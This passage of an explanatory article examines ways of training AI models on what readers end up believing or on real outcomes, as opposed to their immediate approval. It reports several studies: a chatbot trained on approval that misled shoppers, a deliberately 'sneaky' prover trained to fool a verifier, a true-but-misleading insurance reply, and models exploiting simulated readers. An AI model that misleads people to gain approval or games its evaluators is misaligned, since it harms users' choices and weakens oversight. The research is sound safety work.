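Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on 200 people, each of whom shopped once. Ten people used each version in each of ten scenarios. After the second rating, buyers could keep the item or return it.

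| | Trained on immediate choices | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the item | 64% | 23% |

People who used the first chatbot did worse, on average, than if they had bought nothing. Immediate satisfaction with the chatbots was almost the same, so a developer who measured only that would have thought them equally good. The differences in the other three rows are too large to be due to chance.

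A person's immediate satisfaction correlated with their purchase score among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot (p = 0.0005), but not detectably among those who used the other chatbot (p = 0.47). With about 100 people per group, these p-values imply a correlation of roughly 0.34 in the first group and no more than 0.07, in either direction, in the second. Even the larger correlation is modest, and the evidence that the two differ is borderline.

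The comparison chatbot had learned from a simulated customer, so the experiment doesn't show that labels from people would have made it equally misleading. The researchers checked the simulation on ten training scenarios, with 30 people judging each, and the majority preferred the same shop as the simulated customer every time. This supports the simulation, but ten matches out of ten would happen about 6% of the time even if the two agreed on only 75% of scenarios. People were also easy to mislead in this experiment because they had no other way to check a product's features and weren't spending their own money.

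### What a simulated outcome can stand for

In this shop, simulating the outcome mostly means looking up a feature in a table. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can contain errors as long as the chatbot's reply can't influence it, because the chatbot then gains nothing by distorting the customer's expectations. When the 7-billion-parameter model simulated the outcomes for its own training, its average purchase score was 0.12, not far below the 0.18 it reached with the larger simulator.

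But an assistant can still learn a simulator's mistakes. Suppose a simulator wrongly predicts that a herbal remedy cures migraines. Every simulated patient who takes it will recover and be grateful, and training will teach the assistant to recommend it. An assistant and a simulator that learned from similar text may well share such errors.

A simulation can also stop too soon. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error, assuming that each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before. If the simulation covers N steps, the estimated difference in value between two ways of advising people is wrong by at most

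γ^(N+1) × (best result of a step − worst result) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and results range from 0 to 1, the error could be as large as 1.1 after 20 steps but only 0.05 after 50. Simulating 50 steps helps only if the simulation is believable, which is much harder to achieve for a career decision than for a television purchase. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complicated chains of cause and effect.

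The person giving feedback may also see too little of the outcome. In one example, a simulated customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and would have learned that it met the requirement, but not that the cheaper one did too. A label based on the purchase score, here 0.81, would have reflected the extra cost.

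People don't always correct their beliefs after seeing real outcomes, either. *Who's in Charge?* examined conversations in which users adopted false beliefs that an AI had validated and then acted on them, for example by ending a relationship or moving house. Most still expressed the belief afterwards and showed no regret. Some may have regretted their actions without telling the assistant, so the share who felt regret is uncertain. But someone who still believes the bad advice may rate it highly even after living with the results.

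### Training for what readers conclude

Other researchers have based the reward on the reader's conclusion. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write paragraphs that give readers realistic confidence. They first taught it to include phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". Then, in reinforcement learning, a simulated reader used each paragraph to answer a related trivia question, giving a probability to each possible answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the simulated reader gave to the right answer.

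If a paragraph leads the reader to assign 99% probability to a wrong answer and 1% to the right one, the reward is ln 0.01, or −4.6. If it leads the reader to assign 60% to the same wrong answer and 40% to the right one, the reward is ln 0.4, or −0.9. This logarithmic reward is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

Crowd workers then assessed paragraphs on 1,008 questions. With the right answer in front of them, they marked whether each paragraph's main answer matched it and how confident a literal reader would be. The calibration error was 0.116 for the new model and 0.404 for a model trained only to be factual, though their accuracy was almost the same (60.1% and 59.6%). The factual model's paragraphs rarely expressed doubt, so its calibration error equaled its error rate. The new model's wording conveyed its reliability much better, but ordinary readers might already have doubted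 the factual model despite its confident wording.

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tested people who didn't know the answers. They trained a model with a simulated listener that accepted or rejected each reply with the answer blanked out, so it had to go by how confident the reply sounded. The preference labels ranked accepted right answers and rejected wrong answers equally at the top, followed by rejected right answers and then accepted wrong answers.

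Five people then accepted or rejected trivia answers from the model before and after this training. The researchers dropped questions that participants already knew.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Total judged | 79 | 78 |

If the rest were wrong answers or refusals that people rejected, the false positive rate fell from 76% to 41%. People accepted 60% of answers, down from 80%, but made the right decision 69% of the time, up from 52%. Ranking the two models by approval would have favoured the one that misled people more.

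Some of the improvement probably came from the model saying "I don't know", which it did on about 25% of questions in a separate automatic test, up from 1%. That keeps readers from accepting a wrong answer but doesn't give them the right one. In tests with the simulated listener, training on both correctness and the listener's decision worked better than training on correctness alone. The human test can't show whether that advantage carries over to people, because five people judged one model and none judged a model trained on correctness alone.

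### Answers that people can check

A model can also help readers by making its errors easier to find. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier, on school-level maths problems. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on the prover's latest solutions, including the sneaky ones.

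The researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgments. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became longer and harder to follow, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, they checked its solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the prover solved substantially more problems.

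It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call the "legibility tax". In a pilot, ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, but the researchers warn that practice or fatigue may have affected this result.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose training one model only to solve problems and a second, the "translator", to rewrite each solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested something similar. The translator has to keep wrong answers too, so readers benefit only if the rewriting makes the errors visible.

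### Labelling a reply by the beliefs it induces

A more direct label would compare what readers believe before and after a reply. The developer first chooses some claims that matter to the person asking and establishes whether each is true. Readers give each claim a probability, read the reply and give the probabilities again. The label is the fall in squared error, averaged over claims and readers:

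label = (belief before − truth)² − (belief after − truth)²

Truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A positive label means the reply brought readers closer to the truth. The developer can make a preference label by picking the higher-scoring of two replies.

In an invented example, Petra asks whether a travel insurance policy covers skiing injuries. The assistant replies, "It pays medical bills abroad up to £5 million. It includes helicopter rescue. Thousands of skiers bought it last year." Every sentence is true, but the policy excludes injuries from winter sports. After reading the reply, Petra raises her estimate of the chance that skiing injuries are covered from 50% to 80%. Her squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.64, so the reply gets a label of −0.39.

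A reply that only told her to read the exclusions might leave her at 50% and score 0, which is better than −0.39. If a reply said plainly that the policy excludes skiing and brought her down to 5%, it would score about 0.25.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes a similar measure called "belief misalignment". It compares a listener's beliefs with the facts, one feature at a time, before the conversation and after each thing the speaker says. A language model estimates the beliefs, so the measure is easy to calculate, but its accuracy depends on how well that model predicts what people would conclude.

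### Who chooses the claims?

The label can reverse depending on which claims the developer asks about. Suppose the developer also asks Petra whether the policy includes helicopter rescue, which it does. The reply raises her belief in this claim from 0.3 to 0.9.

| Claim | Truth | Belief before → after | Squared error before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy covers skiing injuries | False | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.25 → 0.64 |
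| The policy includes helicopter rescue | True | 0.3 → 0.9 | 0.49 → 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.37 → 0.325 |

The average error falls, so the misleading reply now gets a positive label. Petra asked about skiing injuries, so that claim should count for more. A developer could reduce the problem by having people choose and weight the claims from the user's question alone, before anyone sees the replies. But these people might still miss something important, and their choices could favour one side on politically contested subjects.

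A model could also move readers towards the truth by dishonest means. If the assistant told Petra that the policy covered nothing, she would correctly conclude that it didn't cover skiing. Checking extra claims would catch some of these lies, but penalising false statements separately would be safer.

Asking readers about a claim beforehand can also make them look for it in the reply. To check for this effect, the developer could question some readers only afterwards. If it assigns readers to replies at random, it can compare their final beliefs without asking about their initial ones, though the comparison will be noisier.

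### Cost, delay and missing answers

Collecting outcomes takes longer than asking which reply someone likes, but it isn't always expensive. People in the shop experiment earned $1.10 for about five minutes. At that rate, using people instead of simulated customers for all 10,000 training comparisons, with two conversations each, would cost about $22,000 in payments. A large developer could afford that, but most outcomes are harder to observe than whether a television has 8K resolution.

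Outcomes also vary between readers, so comparing two replies takes many readers. If squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 between readers and two replies differ by 0.1 on average, each reply needs about 70 readers for the gap to reach twice its standard error. The plan experiment had only about seven attempts per plan. A reward model can average out some of this noise over many pairs. A developer could also collect outcomes for a small sample and use them to find where approval doesn't match them.

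The results of medical or financial advice may take years to appear, and by then the model will be out of date and other events will have affected the person. Testing readers' beliefs right after they read the advice avoids most of the delay. It can't show whether they remember the advice or manage to follow it, so some readers would need a follow-up.

The methods from 2024 also all needed questions with known answers. Readers' beliefs about a proof can't be scored if nobody knows whether the proof is valid. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where correct answers are too hard or expensive to get. They hope that a model trained to be checkable on many kinds of solvable problems would stay checkable on others, but they trained on only one dataset and didn't test this.

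### Fooling the simulated reader

Simulated readers make these labels much easier to collect, but a model can learn to exploit them just as it can exploit a reward model. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, its accuracy fell below 20% with enough training in the early rounds. Retraining the verifier on the resulting solutions generally made it harder to fool. In the main game, using a verifier 10,000 times smaller than the prover led to degenerate solutions, including one in which the prover repeatedly said it would introduce "useful concepts" and gave someone's age in dollars.

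A simulated reader may also understand a text differently from a person. In Band and colleagues' evaluation, two people's ratings of how confident the new model's paragraphs sounded correlated at 0.89, but people's ratings and the simulated reader's correlated at only 0.63. Bean and colleagues likewise found that a simulated patient did well on different medical scenarios than people did. Developers would therefore need to keep testing new versions on people, especially once a model has trained long enough to exploit the simulated reader's weaknesses.

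### When preferences should count

For some requests, such as a funny poem about a goldfish, it mostly matters whether the person likes the answer, and there is no need to test what they believe afterwards. People can also knowingly choose speed over understanding, as some of the students who preferred a coding agent may have done, and a label that rewarded only understanding would override that choice.

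Most replies contain both facts and matters of taste, so a developer could judge the facts by outcomes and use preferences to choose between replies that leave readers equally accurate. One answer from Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' trained model correctly named the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, gave its confidence as 100% and added "Duh". A politer version would probably leave readers with the same belief, so a label based only on beliefs would not reward the politeness.
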